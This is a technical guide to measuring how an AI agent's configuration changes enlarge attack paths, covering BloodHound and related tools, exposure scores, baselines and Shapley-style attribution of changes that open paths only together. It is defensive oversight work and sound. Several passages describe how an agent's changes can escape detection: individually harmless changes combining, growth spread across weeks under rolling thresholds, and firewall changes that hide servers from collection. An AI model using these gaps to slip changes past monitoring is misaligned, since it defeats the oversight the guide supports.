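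NetSPA's basic calculation fills in a table with a row for every machine that could start a connection and a column for every port that could receive one. For each cell, the tool follows the route through the firewalls and checks whether their rules allow the connection. A network of 1,000 machines with 20 open ports each has 20 million cells. NetSPA avoids most of the work by grouping machines that every rule treats alike and calculating one row for the whole group. In an example with two subnets of 200 machines and one open port per machine, grouping can cut 160,000 cells to as few as 800. Lippmann and colleagues tested the tool on real networks of up to 3,400 machines and simulated ones of more than 40,000.

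Scanning the network for open ports can miss new routes, because firewalls often accept connections only from particular addresses, and a scanner at any other address will find the port closed. For example, a scan from elsewhere on the network would show no difference after the addition of the rule that let the reporting server connect to the payroll database, but an analysis of the firewall's rules would show the new route.

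A route only gives an intruder the chance to connect. MulVAL, a later tool, uses logical rules to work out what an attacker could do with that chance. *From Attack Graphs to Automated Configuration Management*, by Homer, Ou and McQueen, quotes its rule for moving between machines. If an attacker can run code on one machine, and that machine can reach a second one on some port, then the attacker can connect to the second machine on that port. Other rules determine whether the connection leads to control, for instance through a known flaw in the software on that port. An attacker can gain a privilege through any one of the steps that lead to it, as long as all of that step's conditions are met.

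The example is a simplified version of a real power company's network. The internet can reach a web server and a VPN server for remote staff. The VPN server can reach every office machine, but only one office server can reach the control network. That server can reach only a database of grid measurements there. Staff may also leak their passwords. Even this small network produced a graph with 150 nodes and 173 edges.

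The same logic can join network routes to credentials. An agent might open a port from a build server to the payroll database so that a monitoring program can check that the database is running. A week later, it might save a database administrator's password on the build server to repair a failing deployment. An intruder on the build server could then log in to the payroll database and administer it. Neither change alone would allow this, because the intruder needs both a route to the database and a valid password. NetSPA included a rough version of this rule. If an attacker took over an administrator's machine, the tool counted as compromised every machine managed from it whose remote administration port was reachable.

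The analyst has to combine the route and the credential into one condition before searching for paths, because BloodHound's search treats each traversable edge as sufficient by itself. If routes and credentials are loaded as separate traversable edges, the search will report that the intruder controls the database as soon as the port opens, even without the credential. The analyst can instead do what BloodHound does for DCSync and create a single composite edge only when both conditions are met.

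Some attacks don't need a network route to the target. For example, AWS Systems Manager lets an authorised principal run commands on a virtual machine through AWS's management service, without an ordinary remote login. A graph that required an open port for that edge would omit a real path. The analyst therefore has to decide whether each kind of edge requires a network route.

### Put agents and platforms in the same graph

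An agent's changes may span several platforms, but until recently BloodHound Enterprise covered mainly Microsoft's directories. Early in 2026 it added GitHub, Okta and Macs managed with Jamf (Techzine, 2026). In July it added AWS in beta and Microsoft Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity system for AI agents, in preview, as Kohler (2026) announced in *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*.

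Edges between platforms matter most here because separate teams usually review the two ends. SpecterOps's published list includes edges from a GitHub repository to an AWS or Azure identity that the repository's automated jobs can assume. If an agent gives a contractor the right to change those jobs, and a cloud administrator has let the repository assume a powerful role, the contractor gains a path to whatever the role controls.

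In Entra, Microsoft's cloud directory, an agent's identity starts from a blueprint, a template that many agent identities can share. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) explains that these identities build on service principals, the accounts that Entra already gives to programs. BloodHound draws edges from the blueprint to each agent identity and from there to the matching service principal. Paths can then continue to anything the service principal is allowed to use in Azure. Datadog Security Labs warns that whoever controls a blueprint controls all its agents. Making someone the owner of one blueprint changes a single object, but it could therefore extend their privilege reach to dozens of agents' permissions.

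Another new edge, AZAgent_ActsAs, covers agents that use their maker's credentials. BloodHound can trace a path from an employee who may invoke the agent, through the agent, to the maker's account and everything that account can reach. Shamir says that SpecterOps creates this edge only after confirming how the agent signs in, and leaves out several other relationships that it can't yet collect reliably, such as who shares a connection to an outside service. This keeps false paths out of the graph, but finding no path from an agent is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

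Agents outside Microsoft's system may not have their own nodes in the graph. An agent that runs under an AWS role appears as that role, and one that uses an employee's account appears as the employee. To trace what these agents can reach, the analyst needs a separate list of the principals they use.

### Keep everything but the configuration the same

Two snapshots are comparable if the analyst built them with the same software, scope, edge rules and target set. Otherwise some of the difference between them comes from the measurement. SpecterOps updates BloodHound often, so this problem arises even in a well-run company.

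SpecterOps' *2026-07-29 Release Notes* (2026) announce that BloodHound can now detect another attack on Active Directory's certificate service. A company that installed the update could find new paths the next day that had existed for years. An earlier release described by SpecterOps tightened the rules for several edges to remove false positives, so measured exposure could fall even though nobody had repaired anything. SpecterOps (2026) also changed its collectors in September 2026, correcting how OpenHound collects the members of certain GitHub roles and replacing a source of Okta data that could be out of date. Existing memberships could then appear for the first time.

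When the software is upgraded, it is safer to collect twice that day, once with the old software and once with the new, while nobody changes the configuration. Any difference between the two graphs comes from the upgrade, and the second graph becomes the new baseline. Another option is to save the collected files and rebuild the baseline from them with the new software. This is fairly easy with AWSHound, which collects the data and evaluates the policies in separate steps, but it may not always work with BloodHound Enterprise. SpecterOps announced that from the November 2026 release the product would reject files from older versions of AzureHound and OpenHound. Those files can create duplicate nodes once the product stops correcting their data.

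Scope can also change by accident. When AWSHound can't access one of an organisation's accounts, it logs the failure and continues without that account. If it can access the account next time, the account's old paths will look new. Leaving out the organisation-wide policies has a similar effect. These policies only set limits, so without them AWSHound will draw edges that they would have blocked. *SkyEye* describes how tools that examine AWS with one principal's limited view produce false negatives, so giving the collector's credentials wider read access can also reveal paths that had existed all along.

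For Active Directory, BloodHound Enterprise reports two measures of how much data it collected. SpecterOps defines session completeness as the percentage of computers on which the collector successfully read logins, and group completeness as the percentage on which it successfully read local group memberships. Both count only enabled computers with at least one login in the past 14 days, so a score of 100% can leave out a server that nobody has logged in to for a month.

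In a domain with 1,000 active computers, a rise in session completeness from 60% to 90% adds the logins on at least 300 more computers. If a domain administrator has been using one of them for years, the graph will show a new path to the domain even though no agent opened it. Snapshots with the same score can also cover different computers. If two snapshots each cover 90% of the same 1,000 computers, they could have as few as 800 in common. According to SpecterOps, SharpHound writes a file that records the result for each computer in scope, so the analyst can identify the computers that both collections covered and measure growth on those alone. The analyst should still review paths through the other computers, but list them separately as newly observed and check the log for a change that explains them.

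Incomplete collection can also hide growth. If an agent adds a firewall rule that stops SharpHound from reading a group of servers, their logins will drop out of the graph within a few days, and exposure may appear to fall. A sudden drop in completeness after an agent's change is worth investigating before anyone accepts the apparent improvement.

The set of targets may also grow or shrink between snapshots, because BloodHound assigns objects to Tier Zero by rules, and users can edit those rules. The Enterprise edition's posture page shows the change in the number of Tier Zero objects, and BloodHound keeps a log of changes to its zones. The analyst can measure both snapshots against the baseline's list of targets, then measure the later snapshot again with its current list. The first comparison shows whether the old targets became easier to reach. The second includes systems that became critical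 after the baseline, such as a new domain controller.

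## Score exposure and privilege in a snapshot

A snapshot of a large organisation can contain millions of edges, so analysts reduce it to a few scores. Every score leaves something out, and a change that barely affects one may greatly affect another.

### Exposure and privilege reach

To calculate exposure, the analyst chooses a set of starting principals, *S*, and a target set, *T*. Then

exposure = (members of *S* with at least one path to *T*) ÷ (all members of *S*)

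Once the graph includes the composite edges, a computer can find the exposed members of *S* with a single backward search from *T*. It marks every member of *T* and puts them in a queue. It then takes a node from the queue, follows each incoming edge back to its source, and marks and queues that source if it isn't already marked. It repeats this until the queue is empty. The marked nodes are then exactly those with a path to *T*, and the computer counts how many belong to *S*. The search handles each node and edge at most once, so its running time is proportional to the number of nodes plus edges. For the AWS organisation with some 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges, that is at most about 10.7 million steps. Searching forward from every employee in turn could repeat much of that work thousands of times.

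The choice of *S* affects the result as much as the graph does. SpecterOps counts only principals outside the protected zone and any higher zones, since a domain administrator doesn't need an attack path to the domain. An analyst worried about phishing might use all employee accounts, and one worried about suppliers might use only contractor accounts. The percentage can also fall just because *S* grows. Suppose 400 of 1,000 accounts have a path, and an agent then creates 500 service accounts that have none. Exposure falls from 40% to 27%, although the same 400 accounts are still exposed. Reporting the count next to the percentage keeps readers from mistaking this for an improvement.

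The matching forward search gives privilege reach. It runs once per principal, which is quick for a dozen agents but slow for every account in a large company. The number of resources alone can be misleading, because forty test servers count for more than one payroll database. It helps to report separately whether the reachable set includes any member of *T*.

BloodHound's "impact" measure is similar but counts only principals, which the SpecterOps glossary defines as things that can authenticate. By that definition, a storage bucket of customer records would not add to impact, so an analyst who cares about data has to count exposed data separately.

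When a weakness is a risky setting on one principal rather than a relationship between two, SpecterOps reports it as a "list-based" finding with an impact but no exposure. An agent could therefore weaken a critical account in this way without changing the exposure score.

### Two networks that the scores rank differently

Other scores describe the paths themselves. The simplest are the number of paths and the number of edges in the shortest one. Another is the size of the smallest cut, which is the fewest edges that must be removed to disconnect *S* from *T*.

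Suppose an organisation has ten employees, and the target is a domain administrator's account. In network A, nine employees have no path to it. The tenth administers 12 servers, and the domain administrator is logged in on all of them. In network B, all ten employees belong to a group that administers a single server, where the domain administrator is logged in.

| Score | Network A | Network B |
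|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10% | 100% |
| Number of paths | 12 | 10 |
| Shortest path | 2 edges | 3 edges |
| Smallest cut | 12 edges | 1 edge |

Network B is ten times worse on exposure, but network A is worse on every other score. An intruder who has phished a random employee would much prefer network B, where any account is enough. An intruder who already controls the tenth employee's account would prefer network A, which offers 12 chances to steal the administrator's credential. Network A also takes longer to repair.

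The backward search can record each node's distance from *T*, which gives the length of the shortest path without a separate search. But some edges take more effort to use than others. Passing through three nested groups adds three edges but no effort, and a two-edge path that depends on catching an administrator logged in may be harder to use than a six-edge path made of permanent permissions. Length is still useful when an organisation can't close every path. Ngo notes that some researchers then try to lengthen the shortest path, while others try to reduce the number of starting points that can reach the target.

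To calculate the smallest cut, a computer treats each edge as a pipe that carries one unit and finds the most units that can flow from *S* to *T* at once. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, that number equals the size of the smallest cut. It also equals the largest number of paths from *S* to *T* that share no edges, so the score measures how many separate routes an attacker has. It doesn't measure how many people can use those routes, which is why network B scores only 1.

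A cut of 12 edges may also take fewer than 12 repairs. Ngo explains that one Active Directory permission can give a group rights over every object in a container, and that BloodHound splits this permission into many separate edges. A grant over a container of 200 computers could therefore add as many as 200 edges to the smallest cut, although an administrator could withdraw it in one change.

### Why path counts multiply

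The number of paths is the easiest score to explain to a manager, but probably the worst to rely on. SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025) shows how fast this number grows, using the example of cities that each have a road to every other. Three cities give 6 routes, five give 120 and ten give 3,628,800. These totals include only routes that visit every city, so a full count would be higher.

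Real directories are less densely connected, but path counts multiply in them too. Suppose every path to a target passes through six administrative teams in turn, and an intruder can use either of two accounts in each team. That gives 2⁶ = 64 paths. An agent then gives each team a third account with the same rights, to cover holidays. The number of paths rises to 3⁶ = 729, more than eleven times as many, but nobody who lacked a path before has gained one. The six new accounts are worth reviewing, but the elevenfold increase greatly overstates the change in exposure.

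In *Finding Our Path*, BloodHound's creators, Robbins, Vazarkar and Schroeder, advised readers to "forget about analyzing all paths". They show a total of 20,346,385 shortest attack paths. Listing all the longer ones as well would require finding the longest path, a problem for which no known method is fast on every large graph. They instead tracked the percentage of users with a path to Domain Admin before and after each round of repairs.

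Even so, path counts remain popular. SpecterOps lists the total number of attack paths to Tier Zero first among its suggested metrics for a security programme. *The Risk of Identity Attack Paths*, an article by Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps in Cyber Defense Magazine, says that closing one choke point (an edge where many paths converge) severs 17,000 attack paths on average. But exposure doesn't fall if every account on those paths has another route to Tier Zero.

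### Scores weighted by difficulty or probability

All the scores so far treat every edge as equally usable. Weighted scores are meant to correct this by giving each edge a difficulty or a chance of success.

Wang, Singhal and Jajodia, in *Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs*, borrow their arithmetic from electrical circuits. Each step has a "resistance", which stands for the time and effort it takes. The resistances of consecutive steps add up, like resistors in series. Alternatives combine like resistors in parallel, so that two options with resistances *r*₁ and *r*₂ together have a resistance of

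1 ÷ (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂)

This is lower than either one alone, because an attacker with more options has a better chance of success.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker wants full control of a machine. Exploiting a memory error in a program has a resistance of 10, planting a file that makes one machine trust another has a resistance of 2, and logging in through that trust has a resistance of 1. Three paths lead to the goal, with total resistances of 13, 16 and 23. If the paths had nothing in common, the formula would give a combined resistance of about 5.5. But all three end with exploiting the same memory error, so the combined resistance can't be less than 10. They therefore combine the alternatives before the shared step and then add the 10, which gives 11.9.

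The corrected score of 11.9 is still hard to interpret. The easiest path takes an attacker 13 units of effort, and the existence of two harder paths doesn't reduce that. The score can rank configurations, but it doesn't estimate an attacker's effort. It also depends on the values 10, 2 and 1, which the researchers chose for illustration.

A probability has a clearer meaning. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) calculates the chance that a determined attacker who tries every path will gain a particular privilege. The input for each step is the chance that it succeeds once the attacker has met its preconditions.

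Shared steps cause the same trouble here. In one of their examples, an attacker must first succeed with one exploit and can then use any of five others to reach the goal. Each works half the time. The attacker passes the first step with probability 0.5, and at least one of the five then works with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, so the overall chance is

0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.48

Treating the five routes as independent, each with a 0.25 chance of success, gives a combined chance of 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76, but this in effect allows the attacker five separate attempts at the first exploit. For larger graphs, Homer and colleagues find the privileges that several paths depend on, calculate the result separately for each combination of having and not having them, and average the results, weighted by the probability of each combination. They also handle cycles, which are common in attack graphs. An attacker can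 go from one machine to another and back, but returning to a machine shouldn't raise the probability that the attacker reached it in the first place.

These scores are useful only if the inputs are right, and Homer and colleagues admit that true probabilities are "virtually impossible to obtain". They instead assumed probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for software flaws that a public rating classes as low, medium and high complexity to exploit. In the five-route example, the same graph gives the attacker a 90% chance of success if every step has a probability of 0.9, but 13% if every step has a probability of 0.2.

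Homer and colleagues reply that a calculation with a clear meaning is useful even with rough inputs, because an analyst can trace an implausible result back to a bad input or assumption. This defence is fair for networks full of software flaws but weaker for an agent's permission changes, which have no public complexity rating. A right to reset a password works whenever somebody uses it. The uncertainty is whether an administrator will be logged in at the right moment, or whether the security team will notice.

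The results for networks A and B depend heavily on these choices. Suppose that each attempt to steal the administrator's credential succeeds half the time and every other step always works. An intruder who starts from a random employee succeeds 10% of the time in network A and 50% in network B. Starting from the tenth employee reverses the ranking, with 99.98% in network A and 50% in network B. The 99.98% figure holds only if the 12 attempts are independent. If every server runs the same security product, and it stops the theft either everywhere or nowhere, the chance of success from the tenth employee in network A is also 50%.

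Probabilities may be best suited to login edges, because an organisation can estimate them from its own records. As future work, Ngo suggests using past snapshots to estimate how often each login edge is present, then calculating the chance that at least one path exists at a given time. This score would measure only whether a path is available, not whether an attacker would get through.

### BloodHound Enterprise's severity bands

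BloodHound Enterprise bases its severity labels on exposure and makes no guess about difficulty. According to SpecterOps, the label depends on the percentage of users and computers that can abuse the attack path:

| Severity | Share of users and computers |
|---|---|
| Critical | 95–100% |
| High | 80–94% |
| Moderate | 40–79% |
| Low | 0–39% |

Kohler (2022), in *3 Foundational Pillars for Attack Path Management*, explains the reasoning with the example of a help desk worker called Riley. Riley created a server that somebody later promoted to a domain controller, and Riley still owns it. A tool that judged this setting by itself would report that one person could take over the domain. But the system administrators and everyone else on the help desk can reset Riley's password, and Riley has just run a script that logged in to every workstation to install software. Most of the organisation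 now has a path to the domain controller through Riley's account. A severity label based on exposure would reflect these extra paths, which a label fixed in advance for "user owns a server" would miss.

The labels suit their intended purpose of deciding what to repair first in a network with many old problems. Kohler describes choke points that give 93%, 41% and 10% of users access to Tier Zero. Under the current bands these are high, moderate and low, and it makes sense to begin with the first. The percentages can't be added, because the same user may have access through several choke points. If all three were in one organisation, at least 34% of users would have access through both of the first two, and closing only the largest would leave at least 41% with access to Tier Zero.

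The same labels are a poor way to detect new changes. Suppose none of a company's 10,000 users and computers has a path to Tier Zero, and an agent then creates one that 30% of them can use. An intruder could now start taking over the domain from any of 3,000 places. BloodHound labels the path "low", as it would if only one person could use it. The posture page lets users filter by severity, and a team that looked only at critical paths would miss this one. A path could also grow from 40% to 79% without changing its label. The underlying percentage and count show an agent's effect much better than the label does.

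### When exposure is already high

Exposure can't exceed 100%, so the score becomes less sensitive as the network gets worse. If exposure is already 80%, as Verizon's study found in 16% of organisations, no change can add more than 20 percentage points.

A configuration change may well add nothing to the exposure score, even when it makes an attack easier. Suppose 900 of 1,000 employees have a path to the domain, and each path has at least six edges and relies on an administrator logging in to an exposed server. An agent then gives those same 900 people permission to reset a domain administrator's password. Exposure stays at 90%, but the shortest path drops from six edges to a few and no longer depends on anybody logging in.

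One remedy is to calculate exposure within a limited number of edges, using the distances from the backward search. In this example, the share of employees within three edges of the target could jump from 0% to 90%. Another remedy is to repair the old paths first so that new ones stand out. SpecterOps says that customers often reduced their Tier Zero exposure by more than 30% in the first 30 days, and that one eliminated all its paths to Tier Zero within six months. These are a vendor's success stories, but they suggest that saturation can be reversed.

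The figure most often quoted is that about 70% of users have an attack path to Tier Zero. Ngo attributes it to "surveyed networks" and cites the Cyber Defense Magazine article. The article says that on average over 70% of users in an Active Directory domain have such a path, but it describes no survey and gives no sample size, dates or method. A SpecterOps product data sheet (2025) makes the same claim with no more detail.

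The fullest account is a sponsored article, *From Access to Attack Paths* (Atkinson, 2025). Atkinson says that every BloodHound Enterprise deployment to date has had at least one unprivileged identity with a path to critical resources. He then says that "on average, 70% of non-privileged users" have a path to a high-value target. The sample is therefore probably SpecterOps' own customers, though he doesn't say how many there were or whether the measurements came before or after repairs. The 70% figure also isn't quite the same statistic as the one about Tier Zero, because it leaves out privileged users and its targets include business-critical systems as well as administrators' accounts.

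An average also hides the spread. It would be 70% if every customer were at 70%, or if half were at 100% and half at 40%. The number is a reasonable warning that many organisations start from a saturated baseline, but it isn't a benchmark for judging one's own network.

Atkinson goes further and concludes that an attacker who phishes a random user has a 70% chance of compromising the whole enterprise. That follows only if every path works and nobody interrupts the attack. If attackers starting from exposed users succeeded half the time, the chance would be 35%. Exposure measures who has a path. Converting it into a probability of compromise requires the same uncertain inputs as any other weighted score.

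### Report several scores for each target

Combining these scores into one total requires deciding, for example, how many newly exposed contractors are as bad as a path that is one edge shorter, and there is no good basis for deciding that. The total can also stay the same while one score improves and another gets worse.

Combining targets causes a similar problem. Exposure to a large target set is the share of principals that can reach any member of it, so one easily reached target can hide new paths to all the others. This matters less within Tier Zero, where control of one member often leads to control of the rest, but it matters a lot if the set also includes a payroll database and a source code repository. BloodHound Enterprise can score such targets separately using privilege zones, and SpecterOps notes that the severity of findings can differ between zones.

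For each important target, an analyst could record exposure as a count and a percentage for each group of starting principals, along with the share of each group within three edges, the length of the shortest path and the size of the smallest cut. For each agent, the analyst should record the size of its privilege reach and the targets in it. The entry for a payroll database might read: 40 of 1,000 employees exposed, none of them within three edges; no contractors exposed; shortest path five edges; smallest cut two; outside every agent's reach. If an agent's changes then bring one contractor within two edges of the database, total exposure rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the contractor count goes from zero to one and the shortest path falls from five edges to two. Any probability-weighted score belongs in a separate column, next to the assumptions behind it.

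## Compare snapshots and trace growth to combinations of changes

Subtracting the baseline's exposure from a later snapshot's shows how much exposure grew, but not why. Measuring each change separately may not reveal the cause either, because a path opens only when all its edges are present. A small invented example shows the difficulty.

### Three changes that open a path only together

A company has 400 staff accounts, and the target is an administrator role called A. In the baseline, no staff account has a path to A. An agent then makes three changes:

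1. It lets 120 developers run jobs on a build server, a machine that turns source code into finished programs.
2. It lets the build server assume a deployment role, which installs those programs.
3. It lets the deployment role edit the code of a program that runs as A.

A developer can now run a job on the build server, use the server's access to assume the deployment role, and rewrite the program to do anything A may do. Exposure has risen from 0 to 120 of 400 accounts, or by 30 percentage points.

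No single change or pair of changes adds to exposure. After changes 1 and 2, the developers can reach the deployment role, but the role can't affect A. After changes 2 and 3, the build server has a path to A, but no staff account can use the server. After changes 1 and 3, the server can't reach the role. A checker that added each change separately to the baseline and rejected any that raised exposure would approve all three.

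Privilege reach gives an earlier warning. Change 1 extends each developer's reach to the server, and change 2 extends it to the deployment role. If the company had put the deployment role in its target set, exposure would have risen by 30 points at change 2, before anyone could reach A.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal formal version of the problem. Two capabilities are harmless separately, but a rule gives anyone who holds both a third, forbidden one. Two agents that each hold one of the pair are safe until they pool them. The network route to the payroll database and the administrator's password were such a pair. Spera shows that pooling can't cause this in an ordinary graph, where each edge works by itself. That result assumes the edges stay fixed, but a configuration change adds edges. In the build server example, every edge works by itself and the three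 changes still combine. A graph therefore needs composite edges to represent some combinations, but the analyst has to test changes together even in a graph that has none.

### Four ways to divide the 30 points

Here, adding each change to the baseline on its own does not raise the score, so measuring changes one at a time explains none of the growth.

An analyst can instead start from the later snapshot and leave out one change at a time. Leaving out any of the three changes reduces exposure from 30 to 0, so each change gets 30 points. Each figure correctly shows how much exposure would fall if someone undid that change alone, but the total of 90 is meaningless because it counts the same 30 points three times.

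Someone who checks exposure after every change will probably blame the last one, attributing all 30 points to change 3. If the agent had made the same changes in reverse order, the result would have been identical, but that person would have blamed change 1.

The Shapley value removes this dependence on order. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2024), in *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering*, explain that it is the only division that satisfies a certain set of desirable conditions, and that database researchers use it to score how much each fact contributes to the answer to a query. For configuration changes, the calculation is

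share of a change = average, over all possible orders, of (exposure just after it − exposure just before it)

Three changes can occur in six orders. In each order, exposure rises by 30 points when the last change occurs, and each change comes last in two of the six orders. Each change therefore gets 30 × 2/6 = 10 points, and the shares add up to 30.

This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it is a poor guide to how much undoing a change would reduce exposure. Undoing change 1 would reduce exposure to 0, though a manager who reads that it accounts for 10 points might expect exposure to fall only to 20.

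### A second route to the same role

Later, while fixing a failed installation, the agent makes change 4, which lets the build server assume A directly. Exposure stays at 30% because the same 120 developers are exposed. Somebody who watched only that score would think change 4 had no effect.

There are now two responsible sets, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4}. Although {1, 4} has fewer members, both count as smallest because each set's path needs every change in the set. Bienvenu and colleagues use the term "minimal support" for the same idea in databases: a set of facts that makes a query true when no smaller part of the set would.

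A logical formula can hold all the responsible sets at once:

(1 and 2 and 3) or (1 and 4)

*Boolean Similarity Measure for Assessing Temporal Variation in the Network Attack Surface* (2023) writes whole attack graphs as Boolean formulas. Each bracket in a formula represents an attack path, and its terms are the initial conditions that the path needs. The paper compares the formulas of successive graphs to measure how much a network has changed. An analyst who uses configuration changes as the terms can read the combinations of changes responsible for growth directly from the formula.

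The four methods now disagree in a different way:

| Method | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving one out | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Blaming the change that completed the path | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Shapley shares | 17.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 30 |

Leaving out change 2, 3 or 4 alone no longer has any effect, because the other route still works. Each change's Shapley share is the fraction of the 24 possible orders in which it is the first to complete a path. Change 1 does this in 14 orders, change 4 in six, and changes 2 and 3 in two each. Change 2, for instance, does so only when changes 1 and 3 come before it and change 4 comes after it.

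Undoing only change 4 leaves exposure at 30%, although its share is 7.5 points. Undoing both 2 and 3 also leaves it at 30%. In each case, one responsible set remains intact. Every route needs change 1, so undoing that closes them all. The alternative is to undo change 4 together with either 2 or 3. Which option is better depends on the work that each permission supports.

Other scoring rules give different numbers for the same graph. Bienvenu and colleagues name several, including the Banzhaf index, which averages a change's effect over all combinations of the other changes instead of over all orders. It gives changes 1 to 4 scores of 18.75, 3.75, 3.75 and 11.25, which add up to 37.5 points, although exposure rose by only 30. Another rule, causal responsibility, counts how many other changes somebody would have to undo before a given change became decisive. Change 1 scores 1 and the other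 three score ½ each, so change 4 no longer ranks above changes 2 and 3.

All of these rules rank change 1 first, and they could help sort a long list of suspect changes. But a report on an agent's changes should give the responsible sets and treat any shares as secondary, because anyone can check the sets against the graph, while the shares depend on which rule is chosen by convention.

### Finding the sets without testing every subset

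The direct way to find the sets of changes responsible for growth is to test every subset. Four changes have 16 subsets, 20 have about a million, and 200 have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. AWSHound took 15 minutes to build its graph of a large organisation. If each test took that long, testing every subset of 20 changes would take about 30 years.

There is unlikely to be a fast way to calculate exact Shapley shares either. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that the problem is "#P-hard" even when the search only checks whether a graph has a path from one node to another. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. *The Complexity of the Shapley Value for Regular Path Queries* (Khalil, 2022) studies searches for paths whose edge labels follow a given pattern. For these, an edge's exact share is practical to compute only if the pattern allows no path longer than two edges, and the developers'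 path through the deployment role is longer than that. Khalil also finds that close approximations are practical when the pattern allows only a finite number of label sequences. Capping the path length would meet this condition.

Random sampling gives rougher estimates. The analyst picks 1,000 random orders, adds the changes one at a time in each order, and averages the rise from each change. If a change can add between 0 and 30 points, the typical error in its average is at most about half a point.

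Finding one responsible set is much easier. The analyst starts with all the changes and removes each in turn, putting it back only if the path closes without it. The changes that remain at the end form a responsible set, so 200 changes take 200 tests. In the example, testing the changes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives {1, 4}, because change 4 keeps the path open when 2 and 3 are removed. Testing change 4 first gives {1, 2, 3}. The method is reliable, but it finds only one of the sets, and which one depends on the order of testing.

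A shortest-path search can find the smallest set of changes if each change adds a single edge. The analyst gives every old edge a length of 0 and every new edge a length of 1. The shortest path from a developer to A then has length 2 and uses changes 1 and 4.

To find all the sets, the analyst can search only the part of the graph where new paths run:

1. Search backward from the target in both snapshots, and list the accounts that have a path only in the later one.
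2. Mark each edge that the baseline lacks, and attach the changes that produced it. A composite edge may need several changes. If either of two changes could have produced an edge, record them as alternatives.
3. Remove every node that the newly exposed accounts can't reach, and every node with no path to the target.
4. Follow the remaining paths and collect the changes attached to their edges. Discard any collection that contains a smaller one.

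If the agent made 200 changes and 196 of them affected unrelated systems, step 3 removes the edges of those 196. Testing all 16 subsets of the remaining four changes at 15 minutes each would take only four hours.

This shortcut can still fail when changes combine in many ways. If a path passes through six stages and the agent has opened two new alternatives at each, 12 changes produce 64 responsible sets. The analyst may have to stop at sets of, say, four changes and state that larger ones could exist.

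These methods also assume that adding a change never closes a path, which may not hold if an agent removes permissions as well as granting them. A practical remedy is to cancel any grant that a later change withdrew, apply the remaining removals to the baseline, and then test the remaining grants. This identifies only which grants opened the path given the removals that took place.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

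A fixed baseline stays at one date, while a rolling baseline is always the previous snapshot. A rolling baseline suits a weekly review because the list of differences stays short, but it can miss slow growth completely.

Suppose changes 2 and 3 are in place, but the agent gives developers access to the build server gradually, 12 a week for ten weeks. Exposure rises each week by 12 of 400 accounts, or 3 percentage points. If the company investigates only weekly rises of more than 5 points, exposure reaches 30% without an investigation. If it applied the same limit to the total rise from a fixed baseline, it would investigate in the second week, when that rise reaches 6 points.

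BloodHound Enterprise supports both kinds of comparison. Its posture page lets users pick a preset date range or compare two specific analysis runs. SpecterOps advises using the same filters and similar date ranges at each review, which makes one week's change comparable with another's. But a team that always looks at the last seven days is using a rolling baseline, perhaps without realising it, and should also compare each snapshot with one from a fixed date.

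The choice of baseline affects both the total and which changes appear responsible for it, as it did with the two GetChanges permissions. If the agent makes changes 1, 2 and 3 in successive weeks, a weekly comparison attributes the new exposure to change 3 alone. Comparing snapshots taken just before and just after change 4 shows no newly exposed accounts. The analyst has to look for new paths from accounts that were already exposed to notice the second route.

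Fixed baselines, however, become less useful as they age. After a year, the differences will include much growth that people have knowingly accepted, which makes new problems hard to find. The company then has to move the baseline, and it will treat every path open on the new date as normal. Before the move, somebody should list the paths that will newly count as normal and keep the old files, so that a later investigation can still start from the earlier date.

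### Replay the changes on a copy of the baseline

To test what a group of changes did, the analyst can apply only those changes to a copy of the baseline and rebuild the graph. The copy should include the saved configuration as well as the graph. If the agent relaxed a permissions boundary, for example, the analyst would have to re-evaluate the policies to find which edges that created.

The analyst should first replay every logged change and compare the result with the real later snapshot. If the real snapshot has an edge that the replay lacks, the log may be missing a change, or the edge may come from a login or a platform's default behaviour. Without this check, the analyst could attribute a path to the logged changes when an unlogged change opened it.

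*SPEAR* (Podder, Caglar and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for similar experiments. The tool automatically converts network settings and known software flaws into a planning problem, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. An administrator can edit this model to see how attacks would change. The tool also searches for combinations of edits that would block the attacker, and offers several because the cost of each may be hard to know in advance. SPEAR is meant for strengthening networks, but replaying an agent's past changes also requires editing a model and recalculating its paths. Podder and colleagues say that most existing tools offer poor support for updating attack graphs incrementally and reusing them, so a company may have to write its own replay program.

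Some changes depend on earlier ones. If change 2 had created the deployment role, nobody could have made change 3 before it, and a replay without change 2 would fail at change 3. The analyst can skip change 3 in that replay or treat the two changes as one. Shapley shares need more care because they average over all orders of the changes, including orders that could never occur.

Replaying also separates an agent's effect from other people's. Suppose the agent made changes 1 and 3, but a cloud engineer made change 2. The analyst replays the agent's changes alone, then the engineer's alone, then both together. Exposure is 0% in the first two replays and 30% in the third. The agent's changes were therefore necessary for the exposure but not enough to cause it alone. A report that includes only one of these facts will unfairly clear or blame the agent.

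Shares are especially unreliable for comparing authors. Splitting the 30 points equally among the three changes gives the agent 20 and the engineer 10. Treating each author's work as one unit gives them 15 each, because the path needs both units. If the agent had made change 1 in two steps, by creating a developer group and then giving it access, the path would need four steps worth 7.5 points each. The agent's total would rise to 22.5 points for the same result.

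### Separate configuration changes from logins

The number of attack paths can change even when no agent does anything. Microsoft's *Overview of attack paths* tells customers of its exposure management product that the number can change when a user logs on or off, when someone joins or leaves a group, or when the customer adds or removes equipment or updates a configuration or security policy. Counts can also vary because of how a tool displays them. SpecterOps counts attack paths by day, so its figures may differ when analysis runs fall on either side of midnight. A change in the raw count is therefore weak evidence that an agent did anything harmful.

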